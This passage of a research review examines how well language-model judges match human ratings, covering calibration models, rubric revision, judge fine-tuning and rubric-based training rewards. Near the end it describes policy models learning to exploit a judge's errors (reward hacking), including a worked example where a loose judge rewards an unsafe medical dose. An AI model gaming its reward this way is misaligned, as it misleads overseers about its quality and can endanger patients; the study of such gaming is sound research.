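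None of these experiments has found a quality distinction in a language model that can't be put into words. But most began with human labels or concepts, so they barely tested for one. A direct search would start with pairs that a judge ranks consistently but in a way people cannot predict. It would then train a token on those pairs and test the model's description of the token on a second judge and on people.

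## Statistical models of human and model ratings together

People and a judge often evaluate the same texts, so researchers can fit one statistical model to both sets of judgments and estimate how they differ. These models need human labels, as supervised probes do, but they use only the judge's outputs, so they also work on commercial services that hide everything else. Researchers mostly build them to correct a judge's scores, but the correction is also evidence about misfit. It can help distinguish a judge that only uses the scale differently from one that gives weight to different qualities.

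### Translating the judge's labels

The simplest model is a translation table, which van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*. For each task, they took about 100 texts that had both a human label and a judge's label. They wrote every label as a list with a single 1 in it, so a 4 on a five-point scale becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The judge's lists form the rows of a table Z and the human lists form the rows of a table Y. The weights W that bring ZW closest to Y are:

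W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant of 0.000001 that keeps the calculation stable. Because λ is so small, each row of W nearly equals the proportions of human labels among the texts that the judge gave a particular label. Suppose the judge gave 40 texts a 5, and people gave 4 of those a 3, 24 a 4 and 12 a 5. The row for 5 is then (0, 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3), and the method turns every later 5 into a 4.

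Across three models and 29 tasks, this raised accuracy against human labels by 142% on average. That average depends heavily on tasks where accuracy started near zero. Claude 3 Sonnet's average gain was 117%, and two tasks accounted for nearly 90% of it. Over the other 27 tasks, its gain averaged about 14%.

In one of the two tasks, labelling answers to medical questions, a professional nurse labelled many cases "not medical", while the models tended to choose "non-serious". Translating one label into the other raised Claude's accuracy from 6% to 80%. The judge and the nurse had placed the boundary between the two labels differently, and one or two examples per label were enough to correct most of the difference.

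The other was fluency in SummEval, where Claude's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.7%. All three models ended up between 79.7% and 80.2%, which suggests that the table turned nearly every verdict into the label that people used most. If so, the judges had rarely used that label, but the gain in accuracy doesn't show whether they could tell fluent summaries from clumsy ones. A rank correlation would show that.

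Putting examples of human judgements into the prompt had a much smaller effect, raising or lowering the three models' average accuracy by only about 1%.

### LLM-Rubric

A translation table gives the same answer for every text with the same verdict, whoever the human rater is. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) uses more of the judge's output and models each annotator separately. Its data include conversations in which an assistant helps a user with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Eight of the rubric's nine multiple-choice questions cover particular qualities, such as naturalness, conciseness and whether the citations support the claims. The ninth asks how satisfied the user would be, on a scale from 1 to 4.

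Five versions of the assistant each produced 50 simulated conversations. Three of 24 trained annotators rated each one, which gave 741 usable questionnaires. The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered the same questions one at a time, and the researchers recorded its probability for every possible answer. These probabilities form a list x, which goes into a small network:

z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x])

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)[1; z₁])

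pₐ(answers to question i) = softmax((Vᵢ + Vᵢᵃ)[1; z₂])

[1; x] means the list x with a 1 in front, which lets the network add a constant. W₁, W₂ and Vᵢ are weights that all annotators share, and a superscript a marks the corrections for annotator a. σ maps each number to the range from 0 to 1, and softmax turns the last list into probabilities that add up to 1. The predicted score is the mean of the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities, as in G-EVAL.

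If the shared weight on the judge's answer about conciseness is 0.5 and one annotator's correction is −0.4, that annotator's weight is 0.1, so the answer has little effect on the network's predictions of their ratings. The corrections are zero for an annotator who has no ratings yet, so the shared weight applies.

Hashemi and colleagues trained the network first to predict the annotators' answers to all nine questions, and then to predict only their overall satisfaction. They also tested it on 223 conversations that 13 of the annotators had held with the assistant. The table shows how well different methods predicted satisfaction. The error is the root mean squared error, the typical size of a miss in points on the scale, with large misses counting more.

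| Method | Error, simulated | Correlation, simulated | Error, real | Correlation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the average | 0.82 | – | 0.82 | – |
| Judge's satisfaction score | 0.856 | 0.182 | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| The same, calibrated for each annotator | 0.801 | 0.198 | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| Network given the annotator's own answers to the other eight questions | 0.237 | 0.611 | 0.289 | 0.717 |

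The judge's own satisfaction score was less accurate than always predicting the average, and calibrating it for each annotator barely helped. Adding the eight other questions reduced the error to below 0.5, less than half that of the uncalibrated judge.

The errors and the correlations seem inconsistent, though. Always predicting the average would give an error of roughly the standard deviation of people's scores, or 0.82. A predictor with a correlation of 0.40 can't have an error below 0.82 × √(1 − 0.40²), or about 0.75, if both figures cover the same ratings. Hashemi and colleagues report an error of 0.396, and they describe the correlation as measuring how well the predictions rank the ratings. At least one of the figures must be wrong or come from a calculation that the paper doesn't explain. The correlation roughly doubled to 0.40, which is still modest.

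On the real conversations, GPT-3.5's answers about redundancy and conciseness had correlations of only 0.03 and 0.06 with the annotators' answers. After training for each question, the network reached 0.28 and 0.32 by drawing on GPT-3.5's answers to all the questions. So GPT-3.5's answer to a question was not the best guide to how people would answer it. Hu and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-3.5's scores on one criterion matched the experts' scores on another.

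The annotators' own weights mattered most among the design choices. Removing them lowered the correlation on real conversations from 0.350 to 0.198. Because the annotators differ this much, some of the apparent misfit between people and the judge is disagreement among people.

In the last row of the table, the network received an annotator's own answers to the other eight questions. Its correlation with that annotator's satisfaction on real conversations was 0.717, about twice what it achieved from the judge's answers alone. The eight criteria therefore cover much of what the annotators cared about, and most of the loss in correlation comes from how GPT-3.5 applied them. However, an annotator's overall impression may have influenced the eight answers, as it did for Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers, which would make the criteria look better than they are.

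One criterion did have a fault, but the authors found it by reading the question. It asks whether the number of exchanges was appropriate, and the answers are 1 for too many, 2 for too few and 3 for about right. These numbers don't form a scale, so their average means little. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, so its poor answers don't show how well current judges would do.

### Bridge

LLM-Rubric predicts people's ratings well or badly, but its weights are hard to interpret. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, built a model called Bridge whose parameters have direct meanings. It assumes that an unobserved number, the latent score Z, lies behind each rating. A higher latent score makes high ratings more likely. If ratings run from 0 to K, there are K cutoffs α₁ < … < α_K, and:

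P(rating below k) = σ(α_k − Z)

An ordered logit model calculates the probability of each rating by taking the probability of a rating below the next one up and subtracting the probability of a rating below the current one. For example, with ratings of 0, 1 and 2, cutoffs of −1 and 1, and a latent score of 0.5, the probability of a rating below 1 is 0.18 and the probability of a rating below 2 is 0.62, so the three ratings have probabilities of 0.18, 0.44 and 0.38.

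People have a latent score Z_h for each text and the judge has its own, Z_l. Bridge links the two:

Z_l = β × Z_h + γ × X

X is a measured feature of the text, such as its length, and each feature has its own γ. A positive γ means the judge favours the feature more than people do, and a negative γ means it favours the feature less. The judge also has its own cutoffs, so it can be stricter or more lenient than people even when it values the same things.

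The difficulty is that nobody observes Z_h or Z_l. Bridge gets round this in three steps:

1. Record the judge's probability for each rating. If the judge reasons before it answers, sample it 50 times and count how often each rating comes up. Add 0.01 to every probability and rescale, so that none is zero.
2. Find the judge's cutoffs and one latent score Z_l per text that reproduce these probabilities as closely as possible. The first cutoff is fixed at 0, because adding a constant to all the scores and cutoffs would change nothing.
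3. Fit an ordered logit model to the human ratings, with (Z_l − γX) / β in place of Z_h. Choose β, γ and the human cutoffs that make the human ratings most probable.

For a yes-or-no rating, Z_l is the logit of the judge's probability, log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.73 that a response is satisfactory, and the response is one standard deviation longer than average. Its logit is 1.0. With β = 1, γ = −0.8 and cutoffs of 0, the human latent score is (1.0 + 0.8) / 1 = 1.8, and the probability that a person finds the response satisfactory is σ(1.8), or 0.86. If the judge gave the same probability to a response one standard deviation shorter than average, the human latent score would be 0.2 and the probability that a person finds it satisfactory would be 0.55.

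### Correcting scores with a few labels

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on two datasets. BigGen Bench has 2,780 answers that people rated from 1 to 5 against detailed rubrics. They took 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, each with two answers and a vote for one answer or a tie.

The first Bridge experiment left out the features and fitted only β and the human cutoffs, a total of five parameters for BigGen Bench and three for Chatbot Arena. It used 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 human labels and measured accuracy, the match between predicted probabilities and actual ratings, and calibration on new texts. On average across the judges, Bridge beat their raw verdicts on all three measures on both datasets. The paper plots the gains but doesn't list them. An ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities did about as well as Bridge on Chatbot Arena and clearly worse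 on BigGen Bench, probably because it doesn't use the order of the ratings.

In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini, putting up to 80 of the same labelled examples in the prompt helped only slightly, which agrees with the results of van den Burg and colleagues. Judges seem to use a scale in a habitual way that a few examples don't change, and a simple correction afterwards removes much of the effect of this habit.

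### Length, creativity and bold text

To find out which features distinguish human ratings from those of model judges, Maia Polo and colleagues started with 47 measurements of each answer. Some were counts, such as words or exclamation marks, and others were language model scores for qualities such as creativity and fluency. They merged correlated measurements, rescaled the rest to a standard deviation of 1, and adjusted the significance tests for the large number of comparisons.

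The table shows γ for the features that differed most consistently. On Chatbot Arena, X is the difference between the two answers.

| Judge | Length, BigGen Bench | Length, Chatbot Arena | Creativity, Chatbot Arena | Bold text, Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.43 | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −0.83 | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 |
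| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.78 | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 |
| Selene 1 Mini | −0.44 | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
| Prometheus-2 | −0.74 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 |

All six judges gave less credit than people did to longer and more creative answers, and more credit to bold text. On BigGen Bench, creativity and bold text made no significant difference. The researchers found no significant differences on the technical questions in Chatbot Arena, though the smaller sample makes differences harder to detect.

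The result for length can be consistent with the many findings that judges favour long answers, including Mukherjee and Sitaram's on LLMBar, because γ compares judges with people. If judges like length but people like it more, γ is negative. The results may also differ because LLMBar's adversarial pairs are unlike ordinary chatbot answers.

Maia Polo and colleagues explain the creativity result partly by saying that the judges were not told to value creativity. This is true of the three GPT judges, but the three open judges had a different prompt that told them to consider creativity and novelty "when needed". It also told them to prefer concise answers, which could explain some of their negative coefficients for length. For these judges, part of the gap may come from a written criterion that differs from what Chatbot Arena's users wanted.

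The creativity scores also come from a language model. If that model applies the word "creativity" differently than people do, the coefficient measures a gap in something other than what people call creativity.

### The assumption of one shared score

Bridge assumes that the judge's latent score depends only on the human latent score and the measured features. When that is true, the fitting steps recover the right coefficients. But if an unmeasured feature affects the judge's score and not the human score, it can distort the coefficients of other features, including those that the judge treats exactly as people do.

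Suppose people's latent score is length plus accuracy, and the judge's is length plus accuracy plus formality. Accuracy and formality have the same variance and are unrelated to each other and to length. Among answers of the same length, each extra point in the judge's score then reflects, on average, half a point of accuracy and half a point of formality. The best estimate of the human score is therefore half the judge's score plus half the length. In Bridge's terms, 1/β is 0.5 and −γ/β is 0.5, so β is 2 and γ is −1. Bridge would estimate that the judge undervalues length, although the judge gives length the same weight as people do.

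On Chatbot Arena, the coefficient for creativity is between 0.59 and 0.68 times the one for length for all six judges, even though the size of the coefficients varies about fourfold between judges. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the judges inherited the same biases from similar training. Another possibility is that people on Chatbot Arena like long, creative answers, and that each judge's coefficients are larger the more poorly its scores predict people's votes. GPT-4.1, probably the strongest of the six, has the smallest coefficients, which fits this second explanation. The table isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so a larger coefficient (γ) is only weak evidence of a stronger bias.

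The paper's tests don't cover this problem. In a simulation where the judge's latent score depended on the features through a curve instead of a straight line, the estimates of γ stayed accurate until the distortion was extreme. But the simulated features were unrelated to the human score, whereas the error in the example above occurs because length is part of what people value.

In another test, GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" ratings, and the researchers subtracted a formatting feature from the same model's latent scores. The estimated γ fell by exactly 1, which had to happen because Bridge itself works by adding and subtracting features. In a more realistic version, the researchers told the model to mark down answers with headers. The coefficient for headers fell from −0.36 to −1.01, while the one for lists fell from −0.17 to −3.06. The instruction affected lists, which it didn't mention,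 more than headers. This resembles the spillover between criteria that Hu and colleagues found.

If people and a judge value entirely different things, β becomes very large and Bridge gives the judge's score almost no weight. It then predicts roughly the same distribution of ratings for every text, apart from adjustments for the measured features. This would probably happen with the judges on Samiksha and Pariksha, whose scores had almost no correlation with people's. The correction would improve calibration and accuracy but would not bring the judge closer to the human standard.

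Finding differences in features also takes far more labels than correcting scores. With a tenth of the data, Bridge detected only 14% of the differences it detected with the full data for BigGen Bench, and 8% for Chatbot Arena. Maia Polo and colleagues describe their coefficients as associations because they didn't test how changing the texts affected ratings.

### Item response theory and the difficulty of criteria

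Bridge estimates one latent score from one overall rating. With a rubric of several yes-or-no criteria, a researcher can also estimate how demanding each criterion is by using item response theory, which treats texts as test-takers and criteria as exam questions. The method comes from exam design, and earlier work used it to check judges' reliability.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, applied this to search results. A judge can rank the documents for one search query finely, but the resulting scores have no common scale, so the best document for one query may be worse than a middling one for another. Rating every document against a fixed rubric gives a common scale, but a coarse one with many ties. Their method combines the two:

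1. The judge, Qwen3.5-397B, scores groups of ten documents for a query. The method turns these scores into preferences and fits one tournament score per document, so that the probability of preferring one document to another depends on the gap between their scores.
2. The judge answers five yes-or-no questions about each document, from whether it is on the right topic to whether it treats the topic in depth.
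3. The model estimates a relevance θ for each document by stretching and shifting the tournament scores of each query, so that θ predicts the answers to the five questions:

   P(document passes criterion c) = σ(s_c × (θ − d_c))

Here d_c is the criterion's difficulty, the relevance at which a document passes half the time. The discrimination s_c measures how sharply the criterion separates documents above that relevance from those below it. The last column of the table gives the probability that a document with relevance 0.71 passes.

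| Criterion | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance of passing at 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the right topic | −2.57 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| Contains useful information | −2.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Discusses the particular detail in the query | −0.25 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Directly answers the question | 0.71 | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| Treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The questions' order of difficulty is the one the rubric's writers intended. Even a document that answers the query directly will usually fail the question about depth, which also separates documents less sharply than the other questions do. This kind of analysis can therefore identify a criterion that adds little to a rubric, at least as this judge applies it.

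The model uses no human labels. To test it, 46 annotators with degrees in the relevant subjects gave 7,080 grades to 2,268 documents without seeing any scores. A query's average score correlated with its average human grade at 0.538 for raw tournament scores and 0.795 after calibration. The calibrated scores also matched people's grades for individual documents about as closely as a second panel of annotators did (0.792 against 0.773).

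The same scores ranked a document that people found useful above one they didn't 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the benchmarks' original labels. But most of the graded documents came from searches where the two sets of labels favoured different systems, so the original labels would probably do better on a random sample.

So a written criterion, a judge's reading of it and human judgement can agree closely even when the correction uses no human labels. Relevance to a search query may be an easier case than coherence or creativity, because the query states what the reader wants. Schmidt and colleagues also tried fifteen other versions of the rubric on one benchmark. None reversed a clear difference between two search systems unless it ignored the query or made all its criteria very easy or very hard.

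The difficulties come from the judge's answers, so they don't show whether the same criteria would be equally difficult in people's ratings. If people answered the same five questions, one could fit the difficulties separately for people and for the judge and compare them. If a criterion were difficult only in the judge's ratings, that would mean the judge applies it more strictly than people do.

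### How evaluators combine criteria

Even when a judge and a person give a text the same marks on every criterion, they may combine those marks differently. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, estimate what they call a preference function, which predicts the overall rating an evaluator would typically give from their marks on each criterion.

The usual method predicts the overall rating with a weighted sum of the marks, which fails for many reasonable evaluators. Suppose a reviewer's overall rating equals the lower of two marks. Marks of 1 and 1 give a rating of 1, marks of 4 and 1 in either order also give 1, and marks of 4 and 4 give 4. The best-fitting weighted sum predicts 0.25, 1.75 and 3.25 for these cases, so it overrates the paper with uneven marks and underrates the one with two 4s. Kitch and Shah prove that for some evaluators a weighted sum does as badly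 as guessing, up to a constant factor, even when it includes transformed marks and products of marks.

Their own method assumes only that a higher mark on any criterion never lowers the overall rating. It chooses the function f and a weighted sum g that minimise:

average of (f(x) − y)² + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))²

Here x is the set of marks and y is the overall rating. With λ = 0, f can be any function that never decreases, and a very large λ forces it to be a weighted sum. The method fits f on part of the data with a range of λ values and keeps the value that best predicts the rest. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 ratings, it did nearly as well as a weighted sum when that was the right model, and much better when it wasn't and there was enough data.

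Kitch and Shah used it to compare human reviewers with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Each group had about 27,800 reviews, with marks from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution and an overall rating from 1 to 10.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 0.321 | 1.139 | 1.251 |
| Misalignment with people | 0.971 | 5.157 | – |

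Inconsistency is the average squared error that remains after fitting the best possible function to an evaluator's reviews. GPT-4o's marks predicted its overall ratings far better than people's marks predicted theirs. This is unsurprising because the human reviews came from many people with different views. GPT-4o also used a narrower range of marks, which could make it look more consistent.

Misalignment is the average squared difference between the human function and the model's, given the marks that people typically award. Its square root gives the typical difference in overall rating for the same marks, which was about 1 point out of 10 between GPT-4o and people and about 2.3 points between Llama and people. A model that weighed the criteria exactly as people do but rated every paper 2 points higher would have a misalignment of 4. Misalignment therefore includes both differences in leniency,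 which a translation table could remove, and differences in how evaluators weigh the criteria.

The shapes of the functions are better evidence of real differences. People's overall ratings rose almost linearly with the presentation mark. GPT-4o's rose in shrinking steps when the other marks were 2, and in growing steps when they were 3. Kitch and Shah interpret this cautiously because of GPT-4o's narrow range.

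They also studied the 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026. Contribution provided 47% of the marks' power to predict the overall rating, and presentation provided the least. Raising one mark by a point added about 0.4 to the rating when the other marks were 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. A pure weighted sum predicted new reviews worse than any other setting they tried. A judge could therefore apply each criterion perfectly and still reach the wrong total with any rubric that adds up its marks, including the checklist scores in Hong and colleagues' RULERS.

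Human reviewers also differed in how they combined marks. Kitch and Shah estimated that nearly 16% of paper decisions would have changed if every reviewer had combined the marks the way reviewers did on average. That estimate depends on a simplified model of how the conference accepts papers.

### Is the criterion or the judge at fault?

| Method | What it uses from the judge | Human labels in the study | Misfit it can show |
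|---|---|---|---|
| Translation table, van den Burg and colleagues | one label per text | about 100 per task | different use of the scale |
| LLM-Rubric, Hashemi and colleagues | answer probabilities for nine questions | 741 questionnaires | questions the judge answers unlike people, and differences between annotators |
| Bridge, Maia Polo and colleagues | rating probabilities | 20 to 320 to correct scores, thousands to test features | features that people and the judge weigh differently |
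| Item response model, Schmidt and colleagues | rankings and yes-or-no answers | none to fit, 7,080 grades to test | criteria that are too hard or too blunt for the judge |
| Preference function, Kitch and Shah | criterion marks and overall ratings | about 27,800 reviews | different ways of combining criteria |

Translation tables, LLM-Rubric and Bridge all take human ratings as the target, so they treat every gap between human and model ratings as something to correct in the judge. If people misapplied a criterion, these methods would reproduce the mistake. For example, Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers overlooked more factual errors in confident answers. If Bridge were fitted to those ratings with a measure of confidence among its features, it would probably show a strict judge as undervaluing confidence. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps they find may reflect human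 biases as well as the judge's.

Only human ratings can show that a human criterion is at fault. Signs of this would be that people who apply the criterion carefully still disagree about it, or that their marks on the criteria don't predict their overall judgement. LLM-Rubric tests the second with a network that sees the annotator's own answers, and there the criteria did fairly well. In the ICLR reviews, reviewers who gave the same marks reached different overall ratings, which suggests that the rubric lacks a shared rule for combining marks.

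All five methods work from outputs, so none of them tests Siro and colleagues' claim that human criteria don't match models' internal representations. A large γ in Bridge could mean either that the hidden states represent length differently from people, or that they match people well but the judge loses that information when producing its verdict, as often happened on LLMBar.

Adding hidden states to such a model would help separate these explanations. Hashemi and colleagues propose giving their network a late-layer hidden state from the last token of the prompt, but they did not try it. Maia Polo and colleagues say that Bridge could use text embeddings as features, but they see no clear advantage in it. *Human-Residual Steering* comes closer because its correction combines hidden states with human ratings, but the correction is meant to improve the ratings and doesn't by itself identify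 which criterion the judge applied differently.

Using a hidden state with thousands of entries would also require far more labels than Bridge normally uses. Adding only the output of a label-free probe like Maiya and colleagues' would require just one extra coefficient, because the probe gives one number for each pair of answers. If that number helped to predict people's choices after the statistical model had accounted for the judge's verdict and surface features such as length, the judge's hidden states would contain part of the human standard that is missing from its verdict. If it didn't help, the representation itself might not match the human standard, or the probe might have found the wrong direction.

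## Revising the criteria or retraining the model

Adjusting a judge's scores afterwards, as Bridge does, leaves the criteria and the judge unchanged. Researchers can also rewrite the criteria to suit the judge, or train a model until it fits the criteria. Either change can raise agreement without improving the judgement.

### Criteria drift

People's criteria are less settled than they look in a written rubric. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool for developers who need automatic checks on a language model's output. GPT-4 suggests criteria, the developer edits them, and GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as a prompt for a model judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check that best fits those marks.

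Nine practitioners who had built products on language models each used the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. In their assigned task, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence.

Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. One of the two also twice marked an output as bad, despite not believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

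Participants also sometimes meant different things by the same criterion. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output, but one did not want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike", while another only wanted the symbol removed. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the "#" character and so suited only the second. When asked whether the checks matched their grades, participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, averaging 3.8.

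Some of the measured mismatch may therefore come from the human labels. If a person's early and late grades follow different versions of a criterion, a judge that applies one version consistently can't match them all. The study was small and its sessions were short, so the criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them. They point out that teachers also revise their rubrics as they mark.

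### Splitting and weighting criteria

People's overall ratings can also guide the choice of criteria. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *HD-Eval*, use them to build a tree of criteria:

1. GPT-4 splits the task into a few broad criteria.
2. GPT-4 scores each text from 0 to 5 on every criterion.
3. A small statistical model, such as a regression or a shallow neural network, learns to predict the human scores from all of GPT-4's scores.
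4. To see how much each criterion matters, the researchers shuffle its scores among the texts and measure how much worse the predictions get. They keep the most important criteria and have GPT-4 split those further, down to three levels.

The table compares HD-Eval with an ordinary GPT-4 judge on SummEval. HD-Eval learned from half of the human scores, and the test used the other half.

| Criterion | Pearson, GPT-4 | Pearson, HD-Eval | Spearman, GPT-4 | Spearman, HD-Eval |
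|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.547 | 0.668 | 0.542 | 0.657 |
| Consistency | 0.507 | 0.604 | 0.458 | 0.451 |
| Fluency | 0.479 | 0.580 | 0.460 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.609 | 0.619 | 0.592 | 0.599 |
| Average | 0.538 | 0.617 | 0.513 | 0.535 |

The HD-Eval paper emphasises the 15% gain in Pearson correlation, but Spearman correlation, which depends only on the ranking, rose by 4%, and nearly all of that came from coherence. HD-Eval ranked summaries for fluency slightly worse than GPT-4 did alone. Much of the Pearson gain probably comes from the statistical model learning how people use the scale, which a simple calibration could also do. The ranking improved more on conversations, where the average Spearman correlation rose from 0.590 to 0.638.

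The human weights matter as much as the finer criteria. On SFHOT, a set of short texts generated from hotel data, a single GPT-4 prompt reached a Spearman correlation of 0.364. Splitting the task into finer criteria and averaging the scores equally lowered the correlation to 0.313, while weighting the scores by human preference raised it to 0.432.

Results were mixed with the smaller Llama 2 models. HD-Eval seems to make their ratings of engagingness much worse, but the paper's starting figures for both Llama models are identical to GPT-4's, so those figures may be a copying error.

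GPT-4 wrote all the criteria in HD-Eval, and people contributed only scores. The method finds criteria that predict human ratings, which may not be the criteria the raters had in mind. In the conversation data, for example, factual correctness and richness of content helped predict every rating, including naturalness. This may be a halo effect among the raters.

### Refining a rubric from disagreements

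More recent methods rewrite the rubric itself. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), for example, starts from experts' inline comments on documents. A model uses the current rubric to predict the comments, a judge compares the predictions with the real ones, and another model revises the rubric. This last model receives the criteria that led to each prediction, so it can tell whether the rubric lacks a concern or has a criterion that is too broad. Tkachenko and colleagues suggest alternating their automatic refinement with edits by experts.

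Revising a rubric without consulting people may make model judges agree more with each other but not with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tests a procedure that splits a rubric into small clauses, finds the ones on which model judges disagree most, and has another model rewrite them. Five judges then scored texts with the old and new rubrics. On SummEval, the rewriting raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on a chance-corrected measure. Agreement with human experts changed by −0.007, with a margin of error that included zero. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

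A rubric tuned in this way may no longer measure what its writers intended. In Hu and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-3.5's coherence scores responded more to spelling than to sentence order. An editor looking for a definition of coherence that several such judges applied alike might settle on clean, error-free sentences. The judges would agree more, but the criterion would be closer to fluency.

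People can also loosen a criterion, as the change from "all" to "most" proper nouns shows. It isn't clear from the revised wording whether the participants were sensibly correcting an unreasonable demand or had got used to the model's mistakes.

One safeguard is to compare every revision with the original. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) uses a model to list any requirement that the revision has lost, weakened, broadened or duplicated. This model may also misread the original, so people still need a record of what they intended. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of recommendations for documenting model judges, recommends that users write down the concept they want to measure, how the criteria measure it and the criteria's limitations. It also recommends considering whether criteria written for one setting suit another.

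### Fine-tuning a judge

The other option is to keep the criteria and train the judge. Each training example contains a criterion, a text and the score that people gave it, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce:

loss = −log p(human score)

If people gave a text a 4 and the judge assigned that score a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.5 reduces the loss to 0.69. Judges trained on comparisons learn to give each answer a reward r, so that P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B). If A's reward is 2 and B's is 1, the model predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time.

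*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) lists several trained judges. Prometheus evaluates answers under rubrics that users supply, while Auto-J and Con-J learn to write judgements from examples or preferences. The paper notes that none of these judges can apply a criterion missing from its rubric. The multilingual judges in *mR3* (2025) learned from rubrics in many languages. Human annotators rated how well a sample of those rubrics fitted the task, and most of the rubrics averaged above 2.5 out of 3.

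Training on preferences doesn't guarantee that a judge learns the reasons for them. Zhang and colleagues found that, on RubricBench, three reward models that give each answer a single score picked the preferred answer only 47% to 50% of the time, while judges designed to use rubrics reached about 58%. Because the worse answer in RubricBench often looks better, the reward models' low scores suggest that they had learned features that usually accompany good answers. Fine-tuning also needs many labels, and Maiya and colleagues' probes outperformed it when both used the same examples.

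### Rubric scores as a training reward

A judge's scores can also train the model that writes the answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each medical or scientific question its own rubric, which a model wrote from a reference answer. In one version of their method, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

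Here c is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid.

One question in the training set asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 units, but the safe answer is to start with about 150. Suppose an answer applies the formula correctly, calls the acidosis severe, recommends all 780 units and mentions no risk. The table shows two ways to mark this answer.

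| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Loose judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | not met | not met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | not met | not met |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met | met |
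| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Avoids the overcorrection pitfall | 0.9 | not met | not met |
| Reward | | 0.32 | 0.51 |

The loose judge gives credit for half of a two-part criterion in two places, and a dangerous answer earns half the marks.

The pitfall is even easier to misread. Gunjal and colleagues say they word pitfalls positively, so that meeting one adds to the reward. But the pitfall printed with this question describes the fault of failing to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection. Its printed weight of −1 suits that wording, but the formula replaces it with +0.9. A judge that took the item literally would reward the omission, and the total would reach 0.68.

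In each round of training, the model writes 16 answers to a question, the judge scores them, and the GRPO algorithm makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If the average is 0.40, training with the strict judge makes the 780-unit answer less likely, and training with the loose judge makes it more likely. The model then writes more answers of the kind that the judge misjudges. If a judge shared the word confusions that TED found, they could enter a model's writing in the same way.

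Gunjal and colleagues found clear gains from rubric rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench questions. It scored 23.9% when the judge rated each training answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric, and 35.9% when the judge rated answers using the question's rubric. Physician-written rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, about the same as rubrics a model wrote from reference answers. Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers led to 32.0%. In a separate comparison, a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question.

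The HealthBench gains may be partly inflated, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test answers. The trained models also scored higher on a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% in relative terms, and those scores hardly depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgments.

### Learning the judge's mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model gains from its judge's errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B against rubrics for medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. Their measure is the weighted share of these criteria that all three checkers found unmet.

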